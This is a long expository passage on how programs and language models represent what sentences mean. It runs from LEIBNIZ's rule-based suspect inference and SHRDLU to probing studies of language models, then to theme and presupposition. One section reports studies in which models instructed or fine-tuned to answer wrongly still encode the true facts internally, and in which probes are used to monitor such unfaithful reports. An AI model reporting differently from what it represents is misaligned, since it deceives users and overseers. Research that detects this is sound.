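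The restrictions do help with other ambiguities. In "A man works with magnetic field" (Ostapov's English), the verb and "with" rule out a farmer's field. The program also rejects "A man plays physic" as nonsense, because the entry for "play" does not allow a science as its object. Bar-Hillel's box in the pen is harder, because the restrictions in the dictionary refer only to broad kinds, such as person, thing or place, and one thing can generally be inside another. The record for a thing has slots for its length, height and thickness, so it could hold the size of a toy box, but the restrictions do not refer to size.

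For logical questions, LEIBNIZ also needs definitions, and the chain of definitions has to end somewhere. Ostapov divides the vocabulary *S* into non-overlapping sets *S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ*. He defines the words in *S₁* using only words from *S₀*, the words in *S₂* using only words from *S₀* and *S₁*, and so on. The words in *S₀* are the *primitives*, on which all the other definitions rest. This prevents the circular definitions found in ordinary dictionaries, where "big" means "large" and "large" means "big". The program rarely has to trace a word all the way back to primitives. To determine whether a man with a pistol was armed, it can stop at the definition of a pistol as a weapon held in the hand.

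Ostapov says that primitives have a single, intuitively obvious meaning. "Left" and "number" may qualify, but his list also includes "knowledge", "cause" and "thought", whose meanings philosophers have not found obvious. In practice, a primitive in LEIBNIZ means whatever the programmer's algorithms do with it. That is enough to make the program run, but the layers of definitions built on the primitives are only as good as the primitives themselves.

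### Two questions about a shooting

Ostapov (2012), in *Inference and Plausible Reasoning in a Natural Language Understanding System*, uses a sentence that in better English would be "A man shot a girl at eight in the evening on 7 November at 9 Street1 Street". Following his lists of fields and leaving out the empty ones, we can write it as five records:

| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| person *p1* | man |
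| person *p2* | girl |
| time *t1* | 7 November, 20 hours |
| place *l1* | Street1 Street, house 9 |
| action *a1* | PROPEL, past tense, "shoot"; subject *p1*, object *p2*, time *t1*, place *l1*; health falls to −100 |

"Whom did the man shoot?" is a simple question because the answer is already in the database. LEIBNIZ, the program described in *Question Answering in a Natural Language Understanding System Based on Object-Oriented Semantics* (Ostapov, 2011), turns the question into an action record with the object missing. It then selects the stored actions of the same type and tense and compares their verbs, subjects, times, places and so on with those in the question. Record *a1* matches, so the program looks up *p2* and prints "girl".

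This procedure works only if the answer is stored. When a yes-or-no question concerns a change of state and no stored event matches it, the program prints "No". It would therefore answer "No" if asked whether the girl had caught a cold that week, although the text gives no information either way. A reader who knows the truth conditions of a sentence can tell whether a text makes it false or leaves it open, but LEIBNIZ doesn't distinguish the two cases here.

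"Who shot the girl?" becomes a logical question if the police want a name. Ostapov adds some further facts. Petrov met a friend at the same address and bought cheese after seven in the evening. He is a criminal, and he has a pistol. The program represents its rules as *Horn clauses*, which have the form *P ← Q₁, Q₂, …, Qₙ* and mean that *P* holds if all the *Q*s hold. A simplified version of the rules for this case would be:

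- *shot(x, girl) ← present(x), motive(x), armed(x)*
- *motive(x) ← criminal(x)*
- *armed(x) ← has(x, y), weapon(y)*

The program works backwards from the question, using a method called *resolution*. It takes *shot(x, girl)* as its goal, finds a rule with that conclusion, and replaces the goal with the three conditions on the right. It then looks for a value of *x* that satisfies all of them, using a matching process called *unification*. The facts about the address and the cheese give *x = Petrov* for *present(x)*. The rule about motives replaces *motive(Petrov)* with *criminal(Petrov)*, which is in the database. The last condition requires Petrov to have a weapon, and the pistol satisfies it. No goals remain, so the program prints "Petrov". When asked why he did it, LEIBNIZ answers "subject is criminal", and when asked how, it answers "by pistol".

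If the program has no record of a suspect being at the scene, it can use a stored city map to find a route there from another place he is known to have been, then use average speeds to estimate whether he could have arrived in time.

This is an impressive inference from a few lines of text, but the facts don't entail it. They could all be true even if the friend, or somebody the database doesn't mention, had done it. Ostapov calls the method plausible reasoning and says that an answer is only as reliable as the facts and rules behind it. But the program prints only "Petrov". When he then asks who is planning to rob the office at that address, it prints "Petrov" again.

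A program that drew only strict entailments would miss many of the conclusions readers draw. Nouioua points out in *Using Answer Set Programming in an Inference-Based approach to Natural Language Semantics* that texts seldom mention what is normal, because writers assume that readers know it. Readers fill in these details and give them up if the text later contradicts them. Logicians call such conclusions *defeasible*. Pure Horn clauses don't allow for this, because adding a fact can never remove a conclusion. If the next sentence said that Petrov had spent the whole evening in a police cell, the three rules above would still imply that he was guilty. Ostapov would have to add a special check for alibis, and presumably another for forged alibis.

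A careful reader would say "a man" if asked who did it according to the text, but might suggest Petrov if asked for a suspect. Understanding the proposition includes keeping these two answers separate.

### Four levels of understanding

Ostapov places his program on a scale of four levels:

| Level | What the program represents | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grammatical roles such as subject, object, place and time | Answer simple questions |
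| 2 | Relations between words, in a network with simple nodes | Answer many questions by inference |
| 3 | Typical predicates, with scales for properties and changes | Draw on detailed descriptions of objects and actions |
| 4 | The same, connected to a robot's senses and limbs | Learn basic words from what it sees, and carry out actions |

He puts most earlier work at the second level and LEIBNIZ at the third. The fourth is a proposal, which he also offers as a partial answer to Searle's claim that running a program is not enough for understanding.

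The scale ranks programs by how they represent the world rather than by what they can do with a sentence. It has no obvious place for language models, which answer logical questions without any explicit records.

The evidence that LEIBNIZ reached the third level is thin. In the question-answering paper, Ostapov tells a story in which a captain hears a voice at night telling him to sail north-west, and his men find a sailor asleep in a small boat. Most of the program's answers to the nine printed questions are acceptable, though its answer to "What did the captain say?" gives only one of the several things he said. None of the questions is about what the voice had to do with the rescue, which is the point of the story. The inference paper gives answers about Petrov and says that an expert judges whether answers are valid, but it reports no such judgements. None of the papers gives a success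 rate, a comparison with another program, or a test on texts chosen by someone else. Since Ostapov wrote the stories, the rules and the questions, the results show that the method can work, but not how often it would.

### Blocks, restaurants and a squirrel

Forty years earlier, Terry Winograd of MIT had avoided some of these difficulties by limiting his program, SHRDLU, to a very small world. It controlled a simulated robot arm that moved toy blocks on a table. *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) reports that SHRDLU had a vocabulary of about 200 words and took 5 to 20 seconds to respond to a sentence. Winograd thought machine translation had failed because "the computer didn't know what it was talking about", and he wanted a program that did.

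SHRDLU kept a complete description of the table and could check sentences against it. When Winograd typed that there had earlier been five blocks to the left of the box, the program replied that there had been only four and listed them. It could also use the scene to resolve ambiguity. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" might refer to a pyramid already on a block or to a block already in the box, and only the second existed. The program could use truth conditions to choose between the readings by working out what each required and checking whether the table met that requirement.

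It could also draw real entailments. In a dialogue from *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973), Winograd tells the program that he owns the blocks that aren't red but nothing that supports a pyramid. He then asks whether he owns the box. The program answers "no", because the box contains a pyramid, and in this world a box supports whatever it contains. When he asks whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, the program answers that it doesn't know, since there is no example on the table. That reply would have been useful in LEIBNIZ.

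Winograd wrote much of this knowledge as procedures. The definition of "one" in "pick up the green one" is a small program that searches the earlier conversation for something "one" could stand for. The procedures for grammar, word meanings and reasoning could call each other partway through a sentence. Ostapov later argued for keeping linguistic information in a database, separate from the program code, because he expected code to become unmanageable as the dictionary grew. He was criticising other researchers, but the objection also applies to SHRDLU. Winograd's method lets a programmer handle each word in whatever way it requires, but the programmer has to write the code to do so.

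Winograd wanted his grammar to be good enough that the program would understand any reasonable sentence a stranger typed within its vocabulary. The finished system was more fragile. He recalled in *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd* (1991) that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line and had never tried to make the program robust enough for other people to use.

Roger Schank, at Stanford and later at Yale, covered a wider range of situations in less detail. In his theory of *conceptual dependency*, a program translates sentences into combinations of about a dozen basic acts, such as INGEST for taking something into the body and PROPEL for applying a force. Ostapov adapted his own list of action types from Schank's. Different verbs can share an act, so "Ivan sold Petr the skis" and "Petr bought the skis from Ivan" get the same representation. This suits a representation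 of the proposition, but it discards the difference in how the two sentences present the sale. Each act also has usual consequences, so once a program has recorded that Petr INGESTed a sandwich, it can infer that the sandwich is no longer on the plate.

Basic acts capture little about how events normally follow one another, so Schank and the psychologist Robert Abelson introduced *scripts* in *Scripts, Plans, Goals and Understanding* (1977). Their restaurant script lists the usual stages of a meal out, such as entering, ordering, eating, paying and leaving. Given a story in which John ordered lobster, paid and left, a program with this script could infer that he ate the lobster, though the story doesn't mention it. A script gives a program a framework into which the sentences fit, roughly as the picture of the serenade did for Bransford and Johnson's listeners. Ostapov applied the idea to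 a shipwreck, where people get into boats, may spend many days at sea and may die of thirst.

The program must first choose the right script. Researchers in the field like to tell a story in which FRUMP, a Yale program that summarised news reports, read that the Pope's death had shaken the Western hemisphere and reported an earthquake. Scripts also help least with the unusual events that make a story worth telling, since a writer is unlikely to describe a meal at which everything went as usual.

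The most extensive of these projects is *ontological semantics*, which Sergei Nirenburg, Victor Raskin and Marjorie McShane developed over several decades. *Natural Language Understanding (NLU, not NLP) in Cognitive Systems* (McShane, 2017) reports a lexicon of 30,000 word senses and an ontology of 9,000 concepts. McShane's example is the sentence "A brown squirrel is eating a nut". The lexicon has three senses of "eat". Two belong to the idiom "eat away at", and the program discards them because the words "away at" are missing. The remaining sense refers to the concept INGEST, which has roles for an eater and something eaten. The program fills these roles with a squirrel, whose colour it records as brown, and an edible nut.

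Its restrictions are more flexible than Ostapov's. In the ontology, whoever ingests something must normally be an animal, but the program can relax this for social groups, so it can accept "The fire department eats a lot of pizza". The team used the system in Maryland Virtual Patient, a prototype for training doctors in which users diagnose and treat simulated patients. McShane says that much of the approach is running and that the rest is specified in enough detail to build. Her squirrel example shows clearly what a good representation contains, but not how many of the sentences in a newspaper the system could represent as well.

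### The knowledge bottleneck

These systems all worked where somebody had written down enough facts. In 1973 Winograd called it "folly" to try to give a program everything a person brings to a conversation, which is why he chose the blocks. His successors found out how much knowledge was missing. For example, Ostapov's article on shooting a person lists money, revenge and enmity as motives, but doesn't mention self-defence or a man who fired by accident while cleaning his gun. These can be added, but every subject has a similar list of things to add, and nobody knows in advance which ones a text will need.

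Adding knowledge also makes some sentences harder for a program to interpret. McShane notes that her lexicon has several dozen senses of "take", and that most sentences contain more than one highly ambiguous word. Five words with four senses each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Each new sense lets the program understand sentences it couldn't before, but can also make it misread sentences it used to get right.

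The most determined attempt to write everything down was Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984. By the time he died in 2023, it held tens of millions of assertions but had not become the general reader of English he had hoped for. Most researchers had abandoned this approach long before. In *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026), Popescu-Belis recalls the very high cost of building translation systems with an explicit representation of meaning. He also quotes a remark attributed to the head of a speech-recognition team in the 1980s, "Whenever I fire a linguist our system performance improves." From the 1990s, statistical models that learned from text overtook rules written by hand, and neural networks later replaced the statistical models.

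Winograd also changed his mind. In *Thinking machines*, he argued that artificial intelligence, as researchers then conceived it, could achieve only intelligence like that of a bureaucracy. A bureaucracy handles each case by fitting it into categories set in advance. This resembles the explanation of Petrov's motive, which was that he belonged to the category of criminals.

McShane replied that researchers had abandoned knowledge-based methods without giving them a fair trial. Computers had improved enormously since the 1980s, so comparing the old systems with modern statistical ones proved little. She also argued that many statistical systems had only replaced one kind of manual work with another, because people had to label thousands of examples instead of writing dictionaries. This was a good argument against the systems of the time, but it is much weaker against language models, which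 learn mostly from unlabelled text. Popescu-Belis says that OpenAI needed only tens of thousands of human-written instructions and answers to turn one of its models into a cooperative assistant, which is far less work than building Cyc. McShane thought it hardly possible that methods of this general sort would ever achieve real understanding. Whether or not this counts as understanding, language models now answer questions about a far wider range of ordinary text than any system with a hand-written lexicon.

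The defenders' better argument is that people can read an explicit representation. Saba cites the computer scientist John McCarthy's view that we need such structures to build systems we can understand. Winograd said in his 1971 report that writing his program forced him to make his knowledge of language explicit and exposed gaps in linguists' theories. Language models don't offer this benefit as readily. Popescu-Belis observes that someone who can build a clock understands how to measure time, but the builders of chatbots have learned surprisingly little about how people understand language.

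Explicit representations are easier to inspect than the numbers inside a neural network, which researchers can also examine, but with more effort and less certainty. A readable system can still be hard to understand, because no one can hold 30,000 word senses and their interactions in mind. But being able to read its rules helps when an answer matters. A lawyer defending Petrov could ask for the program's reasoning, find the rule that assigns every criminal a motive for murder, and have someone delete it.

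## Do language models represent what a sentence says?

Petrov's lawyer couldn't do this with a language model, because nobody wrote its rules. If the model has recorded that the man shot the girl, the record is somewhere in its *activations*, the thousands of unlabeled numbers it computes while processing the sentence. Researchers look for such records by trying to read a fact off the activations, and by changing the activations to see whether the output changes to match.

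### Probing and intervening

To read a fact off the activations, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier separate from the language model. Suppose they want to know whether a network represents the fact that a chest is empty. They run it on many short texts, some of which leave the chest empty, and save the activations at one layer for each text as a list of numbers **x**. The probe computes a score, **w · x** + *b*. Training adjusts the weights **w** and the constant *b* until the score is positive for empty chests and negative for the others. The researchers then test the probe on new texts. They keep the probe simple so that it can only read an answer already present in the activations, not compute one itself.

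A successful probe can still mislead. It may have learned something that merely correlates with the property. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* gives the example of a probe for politicians, which may instead detect politics, or people, unless the contrasting examples rule these out. Even an untrained network passes on some information about the words it receives, so researchers have to check that probes do better on a trained one. The most serious problem is that a model may contain information without using it, much as a tree's rings hold a record of past rainfall that the tree doesn't use.

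Interventions test whether a model uses a pattern in its activations. Researchers change some of the activations, leave the rest alone and let the network continue. If they insert the pattern for an empty chest and the model stops producing sentences in which somebody takes an apple out of the chest, the model was using that pattern.

Failed probes are hard to interpret too. Researchers trained a small model, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Simple probes for black and white discs did badly. Another team then probed for "mine" and "yours", as seen by the player about to move, and could read nearly every square correctly. When both teams altered the model's record of the board, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

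Board games and other toy worlds are common in this research because the experimenter knows every fact in them. In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) make this knowledge a formal requirement. They start from a causal model of how the text was produced and ask whether the network has learned to represent that model's hidden variables.

### Beakers and chests

Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, applied both methods to short stories about objects. They further trained two early language models, BART and T5, on two kinds of text. Alchemy texts list the contents of some beakers and then give instructions to drain, pour or mix them. TextWorld texts are transcripts of an adventure game with rooms, keys and chests. The probe had to recover the final situation, including facts that the text never states. For example, if a chest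 contains only a key and the next sentence is "You pick up the key", the chest is now empty.

The table gives the percentage of objects, and of whole situations, for which the probe got every fact right.

| Method | Alchemy, objects | Alchemy, situations | TextWorld, objects | TextWorld, situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Probe on an untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
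| Guess that nothing has changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |
| Guess the commonest final state | 32.4 | 0.0 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

T5 contained more information about the final situation than the words alone could explain, but the probe recovered a complete set of beakers only one time in seven. Li and colleagues point out that most people would find these tasks very simple.

Their intervention is more convincing. They took two texts with the same opening, after which the first beaker is drained in one text and the second beaker in the other. They copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the run on the second text into the run on the first. No actual text produced this combination of activations, but it should represent both beakers as empty if the activations record what is in each beaker. Of the instructions T5 then wrote, 75.4% made sense with both beakers empty, up from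 37.9% and 29.1% for the two original runs. BART reached 57.7%, up from 20.4% and 16.1%.

*Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) reported less encouraging results. It judged models of this kind by their predictions instead of by probes, and concluded that the models failed either to capture the state of the world or to use it.

### Joining a property to its owner

To represent the propositions in "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", a model has to connect nursing with Greg and physics with Laura, so finding the names and occupations in its activations is not enough. Researchers call this connection *binding*. It serves the same purpose as the order of the arguments in *shoot(man, girl)*.

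Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, tried to extract whole propositions from Tulu-2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2. Each text contained six propositions, giving the country, occupation and favourite food of two people. Separate probes identified the names, countries, occupations and foods. To match each name with the right attributes, the researchers looked for a part of the activations in which "Greg" resembles "nurse" more than "physicist" when the text says Greg is a nurse. They found that 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough. When they swapped this part between two names, the model's answers about the two people also swapped.

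They trained the probes only on template sentences, then tested them on short stories and their Spanish translations. They also asked the model for the same facts. In the table, "all six" is the percentage of texts for which every proposition was right. "Overlap" is the number of propositions in both the answer and the truth, divided by the number in either.

| Text | Probes, all six | Probes, overlap | Model's answers, all six | Model's answers, overlap |
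|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 97 | 0.99 | 100 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 55 | 0.90 | 93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish stories | 26 | 0.78 | 40 | 0.78 |
| Templates, with the instruction "Always answer the opposite" | 98 | 0.99 | 7 | 0.49 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly | 9 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.00 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that a model may represent a text faithfully and still report it unfaithfully. The last row is better evidence for this than the result for "Always answer the opposite", since anyone who follows that instruction has to know the right answer first. Judged by its answers, the model in the last row couldn't understand Spanish, yet many of the propositions could still be read from its representations. The method has limits, however. With three people instead of two, the measure of resemblance did not clearly separate the second from the third.

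In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) worked out how a model finds the right individual when asked a question. They tested nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. In one text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. They copied the activations at the last word of the second text into the run on the first, just before the model retrieved its answer.

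If those activations hold a position, "the second pair", the model should now answer "jam". If they hold the name "Ann", it should answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the first text. If they hold a pointer to the answer itself, it should answer "pie". All three happened, in proportions that depended on the pair's place in the list. In lists of twenty pairs, position controlled the answer at the beginning and the end, but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the other two mechanisms mattered more. A formula that combined all three predicted the model's output probabilities with 95% agreement. The model's record of a fact like *loves(Ann, pie)* therefore depends partly on where the fact appears in the list, unlike the logical formula, which is the same wherever it is written.

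None of these sentences makes sense with the roles reversed, because pies don't love people. Sentences about shootings are harder, since either person could have fired. In *Do Large Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?*, Denning and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of sentences in which the same person acted with pairs in which the roles were reversed. People judge sentences to be more alike when the roles match. In the four models tested, overall similarity between activations depended mainly on the sentences' grammar and little on who had done what. But some attention heads, which carry information from one word to another, did capture the roles regardless of grammar. Overall similarity can miss information that takes up a small part of the activations but still determines the answer, as the information in Feng's 50 dimensions did.

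### Seven boxes

The facts in a story usually change as it goes along. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, gave models descriptions of seven boxes, followed by instructions such as "Remove the jar from Box 2". Each text ended with "Box 1 contains the", which the model had to complete.

The researchers first asked whether the model kept a running inventory of the boxes. They trained probes on the activations at the final "the" to predict which box each object was in. In CodeLlama-13B, a Meta model from 2023, these probes were right less than 30% of the time for objects in the text, where chance was about 12%. Probes that only had to predict whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90%, against a chance level of 50%. The model apparently gathered information about one box once the question specified it, rather than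 keeping a list of them all.

This seems different from the beaker result, which may be partly because the models are designed differently. BART and T5 process a passage in both directions, so the activations for "the first beaker" can reflect a draining that comes later. CodeLlama works only from left to right, so its activations for a phrase can't reflect later text. Keeping no inventory also isn't obviously a failure of understanding, since a person with the page in front of them would probably look back too.

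When an object was removed from a box in the text, a probe could detect the removal both at the word for the object and, more accurately, at the box's number. Tang and colleagues erased the signal at the number, and the model still left the object out of its answer. When they erased the signal at the word for the object, the model included the object again. The model didn't use the signal that the probe read more accurately, which probing alone could not have shown.

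A mark on the object shows that it has been removed, but not from which box. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would omit objects from boxes that still contained them, and tested this in three situations.

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B wrongly omits the object | Llama-3.1-70B wrongly omits it |
|---|---|---|
| "Remove the hat from Box 0", when the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Remove a pill from one box, when another box also has a pill | 56% | 27% |
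| Remove a peach from one box, then put it in another | 62% | 1% |

The failure with the hat is the least serious, because a helpful reader might suppose that the writer had mistaken the box. That explanation doesn't work for the pills. Erasing the mark restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures with the hat and the pills, which is good evidence that the mark had caused those failures.

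These models had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Models that write out the steps do better at such tasks, and Tang and colleagues suggest this is because each step covers a shorter stretch of text. The models tested are also far from the strongest available. Outside researchers can examine the inner workings of a model only if its weights are public, so the most detailed evidence tends to concern models smaller and older than the ones most people use.

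### Three tiers and the sale of the skis

Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators*, arrange findings like these in three tiers, each with its own kind of mechanism.

*Conceptual understanding* means connecting different descriptions of the same thing. A language model does this through *features*. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that the network has learned to use to represent one thing or property. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in their model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to phrases such as "the colored bridge in SF", to mentions of the bridge in other languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the bridge.

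*State-of-the-world understanding* means connecting features into facts and keeping those facts up to date. Othello-GPT's record of the board is the clearest example, since a single move can flip discs in several directions.

In *principled understanding*, a model replaces a collection of facts with a rule that generates them. It does this with a *circuit*, a group of components that together carry out a procedure. The best-studied case is a tiny network trained to add numbers on a clock face with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get the new ones right too. Researchers found that it had learned to turn the numbers into angles *A* and *B* and combine them with the trigonometric formula cos(*A* + *B*) = cos *A* cos *B* − sin *A* sin *B*. Because angles repeat after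 a full turn, the network did not need a separate step to subtract 113.

A model could represent "Ivan sold Petr the skis for ten roubles" at different tiers. At the conceptual tier, it would have a feature for selling that also responds to the Russian verb and to "Petr bought the skis from Ivan". At the next tier, it would record that Petr now has the skis and Ivan has the money, and would update that record if Petr sold the skis on. At the top tier, it would have a procedure that transfers the goods to the buyer and the money to the seller, whatever the goods are. One could test for this procedure with a long chain of sales of something nobody has ever sold before.

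The studies of binding and of boxes suggest that models can do a fair amount of what the middle tier requires, though not always reliably. Evidence for the top tier comes mostly from arithmetic and other narrow tasks, not from verbs like "sell". A reader can say who sold what to whom without a general procedure, but answering Ostapov's logical questions about unfamiliar situations takes either a general procedure or a very large number of memorised cases.

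### Entailment, negation and reversed roles

Early models failed some simple tests of what follows from a sentence. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied models, including Google's BERT, trained to recognise when one sentence entails another. Given "The doctor was paid by the actor", these models tended to accept that the doctor paid the actor, because the premise contained every word of the conclusion. Ettinger (2020), in *What BERT Is Not*, found that BERT largely ignored negation, and still preferred "bird" to "tree" to complete "A robin is not a". BERT was better at distinguishing sentences that reversed who served whom in a restaurant, though it was less sensitive to the difference than people are.

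These failures are now mainly of historical interest. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe how quickly newer models came close to perfect scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of tests that both include entailment. By 2025 models were also performing at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which requires writing proofs without dropping a "not" or confusing which number divides which.

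Inferences that depend on knowledge of the world proved harder for a while. Keller and Eisenmann report a 2023 test in which a transparent bag of popcorn is labeled "chocolate". Anyone who looks at the bag can see the popcorn, but OpenAI's GPT-3.5 often answered as if the person in the story would believe the label. A later study found that many such errors disappeared once the text spelled out what transparency implies, which the models had failed to infer from the word "transparent".

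Success on a test also doesn't show how a model reached the answer. Beckmann and Queloz describe studies of syllogisms in which researchers found a circuit that follows the logical form and other mechanisms that respond to whether the content is plausible. The model readily accepted that all apples are fruits, given that all apples are edible fruits and all edible fruits are fruits. It was less willing to accept "All apples are vegetations. All vegetations are institutions. Some apples are institutions", which is equally valid if apples exist. People have the same weakness, which psychologists call belief bias, so it can't by itself show that a model lacks understanding.

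Beckmann and Queloz partly explain how a network represents negation. They say it can register that the Golden Gate Bridge is not in Los Angeles by lowering the activation of its Los Angeles feature. If networks represented negation only in this way, they could hardly distinguish a text that denies something from one that doesn't mention it. LEIBNIZ had the same problem with the girl's cold. But the TextWorld probes had to sort propositions into true, false and unknown, and they did so far better on a trained network than on an untrained one. A discussion of *How well do truth probes generalise* reports that probes trained to separate true statements from false ones often still worked on negated statements in LLaMA-2-70B, a model from 2023.

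### Is this only statistics of text?

Sceptics can accept all these results and still deny that the models grasp any propositions. On their view, whatever a model learns from predicting tokens must be a pattern in text, and a probe merely finds that pattern. In *Large language models have learned to use language*, Lupyan quotes Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who hold that such systems "only manipulate the form of language, with neither understanding nor communicative intent". Lupyan replies that this insults the hundreds of millions of people who use ChatGPT, who can surely tell competent language from parroting. This is a weak argument, because a system can be useful to many people whatever goes on inside it.

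A better reply is that the training task doesn't determine how a network performs it. Keller and Eisenmann say the sceptical argument rests on a mistake about optimisation. To predict what people will write about a beaker, it helps to know whether anything is left in it. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* makes a similar point about belief. A system may come to track the truth because doing so serves some other goal, so finding out whether it does is largely a matter of experiment.

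The experiments count against the simplest sceptical view, that a model just continues familiar strings of words. No text given to T5 said that both beakers had been drained, yet after the splice it mostly wrote as though both were empty. A sceptic can reply that the spliced activations were themselves products of text statistics, which is true, but they could still represent a situation. A pattern of activations that records which beaker is empty, or who the nurse is, functions much like a proposition if it changes with the situation described, survives translation into Spanish and alters what the model writes when somebody edits it. Whether it is also about real beakers is a separate question, since everything in these experiments came from text.

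A language model's representation of what a sentence says may differ in kind from a person's. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) used interventions to trace how changing one word in a sentence can change which person or thing a language model links a pronoun to. The paper claims only that the network's internal model does the same job on that task as a human reader's, not that it is the same kind of model.

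The sceptics' best evidence is now that these representations are unreliable. A model can lose track of the pill in one box when someone takes a different pill out of another. SHRDLU would not have made that mistake with its blocks, because it kept a description of the whole table, but it couldn't handle questions about anything outside its blocks world.

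## What does the arrangement of a sentence tell its reader?

Schank's programs stored "Ivan sold Petr the skis" and "Petr bought the skis from Ivan" as the same event, but speakers don't choose between such sentences at random. In Kobozeva's example, Ivan's girlfriend regards kindness as a weakness, so she was annoyed that Ivan had lent Petr a large sum of money. It would be odd to say she was annoyed that Petr had borrowed a large sum from Ivan, although both describe the same loan. She was annoyed by what Ivan did, and "lent" emphasises his part in the event.

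Such differences belong to the communicative aspect of an utterance, or its packaging. Kobozeva compares it to toothpaste packaging, which affects sales more or less regardless of what is in the tube. The comparison nearly fits the skis example, where a reader could ignore the packaging and keep almost all the content, but with some sentences the reader would lose facts as well.

### Six headlines about one event

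To decide whether two related statements differ only in packaging, Kobozeva asks whether each must be true whenever the other is. If so, they express the same proposition. The two sentences about the skis pass this test. She then takes some headlines from Fowler and colleagues (1979), all about one event:

| Headline | What changes |
|---|---|
| Police shot dead Africans | Gives the act, who did it and who died |
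| Africans shot dead by the police | Moves the police to the end |
| Africans shot dead | Leaves out the police |
| Africans died | Turns a killing into a death without a cause |
| ...deaths... | Leaves out who died |
| Factionalism caused deaths | Brings in a different cause |

Only the two headlines that mention the police pass the test. Moving the police to the end plays down their responsibility, but the headline still can't be true unless they did the shooting. "Africans shot dead" could be true if somebody else had fired, and "Africans died" would be true if an epidemic had killed them. "Factionalism caused deaths" doesn't follow from any of the others. An editor who prints "Africans died" changes the proposition as well as the wording, and someone who sees only that headline can't learn from it that the police shot anyone.

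Some pairs are harder to classify. Kobozeva treats "They loaded the watermelons onto the barge" and "They loaded the barge with watermelons" as different packaging, but she also says that "the watermelons" suggests all of them were loaded, while "the barge" suggests it was full. If no melons remain on the quay and the barge is half empty, the first sentence is true but the second is debatable, so it isn't obvious that the two express the same proposition.

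### Theme, givenness and contrast

The *theme* of a sentence is what the speaker is talking about, and the *rheme* is what the speaker says about it. In "The dog bit the boy", the theme is normally the dog, and the rheme is that it bit the boy. In "The boy was bitten by the dog", the theme is the boy. Kobozeva compares the theme to the heading in an index under which a hearer files the information. The theme often comes first, but not always. Most readers will file "Archaeologists have discovered new facts about the culture of medieval Rus" under Rus, not under archaeologists.

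Speakers also adjust their sentences to what they think is on the hearer's mind. Information is *given* if speakers suppose the hearer is already thinking of it, and *new* if they suppose they are introducing it. Someone who says "I bought it at the gallery" in a conversation about a painting treats the painting as given and the gallery as new. Speakers usually express given information with less stress or with a pronoun such as "it".

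Information can be known to the hearer without being given. When somebody says "I've found your passport", the hearer knows he has a passport, but he may have been thinking about lunch. The passport is known but new, and if the speaker said "I've found it", the hearer would have to ask what. Information can also be given without being known. Suppose one person asks, "Is he ill?" and another answers, "No, but he SAYS he's ill." The idea that he is ill is given, because the question has just raised it. It can't be known, since the person asking didn't know and the person answering denies it. To predict when "it" will do, a program that lists everything the hearer knows would therefore also need a record of what the conversation has just brought up.

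Not all linguists use the term this way. *Basic Notions of Information Structure* counts something as given if it is already in the *common ground*, which is what the people in a conversation jointly take for granted. On that definition, the passport could count as given even while its owner is thinking about lunch.

*Contrast* adds a set of candidates. A speaker who says "IVAN turned on the radio", with heavy stress on the name, takes it as known that somebody turned it on and supposes that the hearer has some possible people in mind, perhaps everyone who was in the room. The new information is which of them did it. If the hearer thinks nobody touched the radio, the speaker was wrong to treat that much as known, whether or not it was Ivan.

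### What a speaker takes for granted

The claim that somebody turned on the radio is a presupposition, since the speaker takes it for granted. Linguists identify presuppositions by denying a sentence or turning it into a question and seeing which of its consequences survive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) applies this test to the knave of the nursery rhyme:

| Sentence | Did somebody steal the tarts? | Did the knave break the law? |
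|---|---|---|
| It's the knave that stole the tarts | Yes | Yes |
| It isn't the knave that stole the tarts | Yes | Not stated |
| Is it the knave that stole the tarts? | Yes | Not stated |
| If it's the knave that stole the tarts, he will be punished | Yes | Not stated |

The knave's guilt is an ordinary entailment, so it no longer follows once the speaker stops asserting the sentence, but the presupposition that somebody stole the tarts normally remains. Many common words carry presuppositions too. Saying that China has stopped stockpiling metals, or that it hasn't, presupposes that it used to. "Know" normally presupposes that what follows it is true, and "too" that the same thing holds of somebody else. A presupposition doesn't survive if the speaker denies it along with the sentence, as in "It isn't the knave that stole the tarts, because there is no knave."

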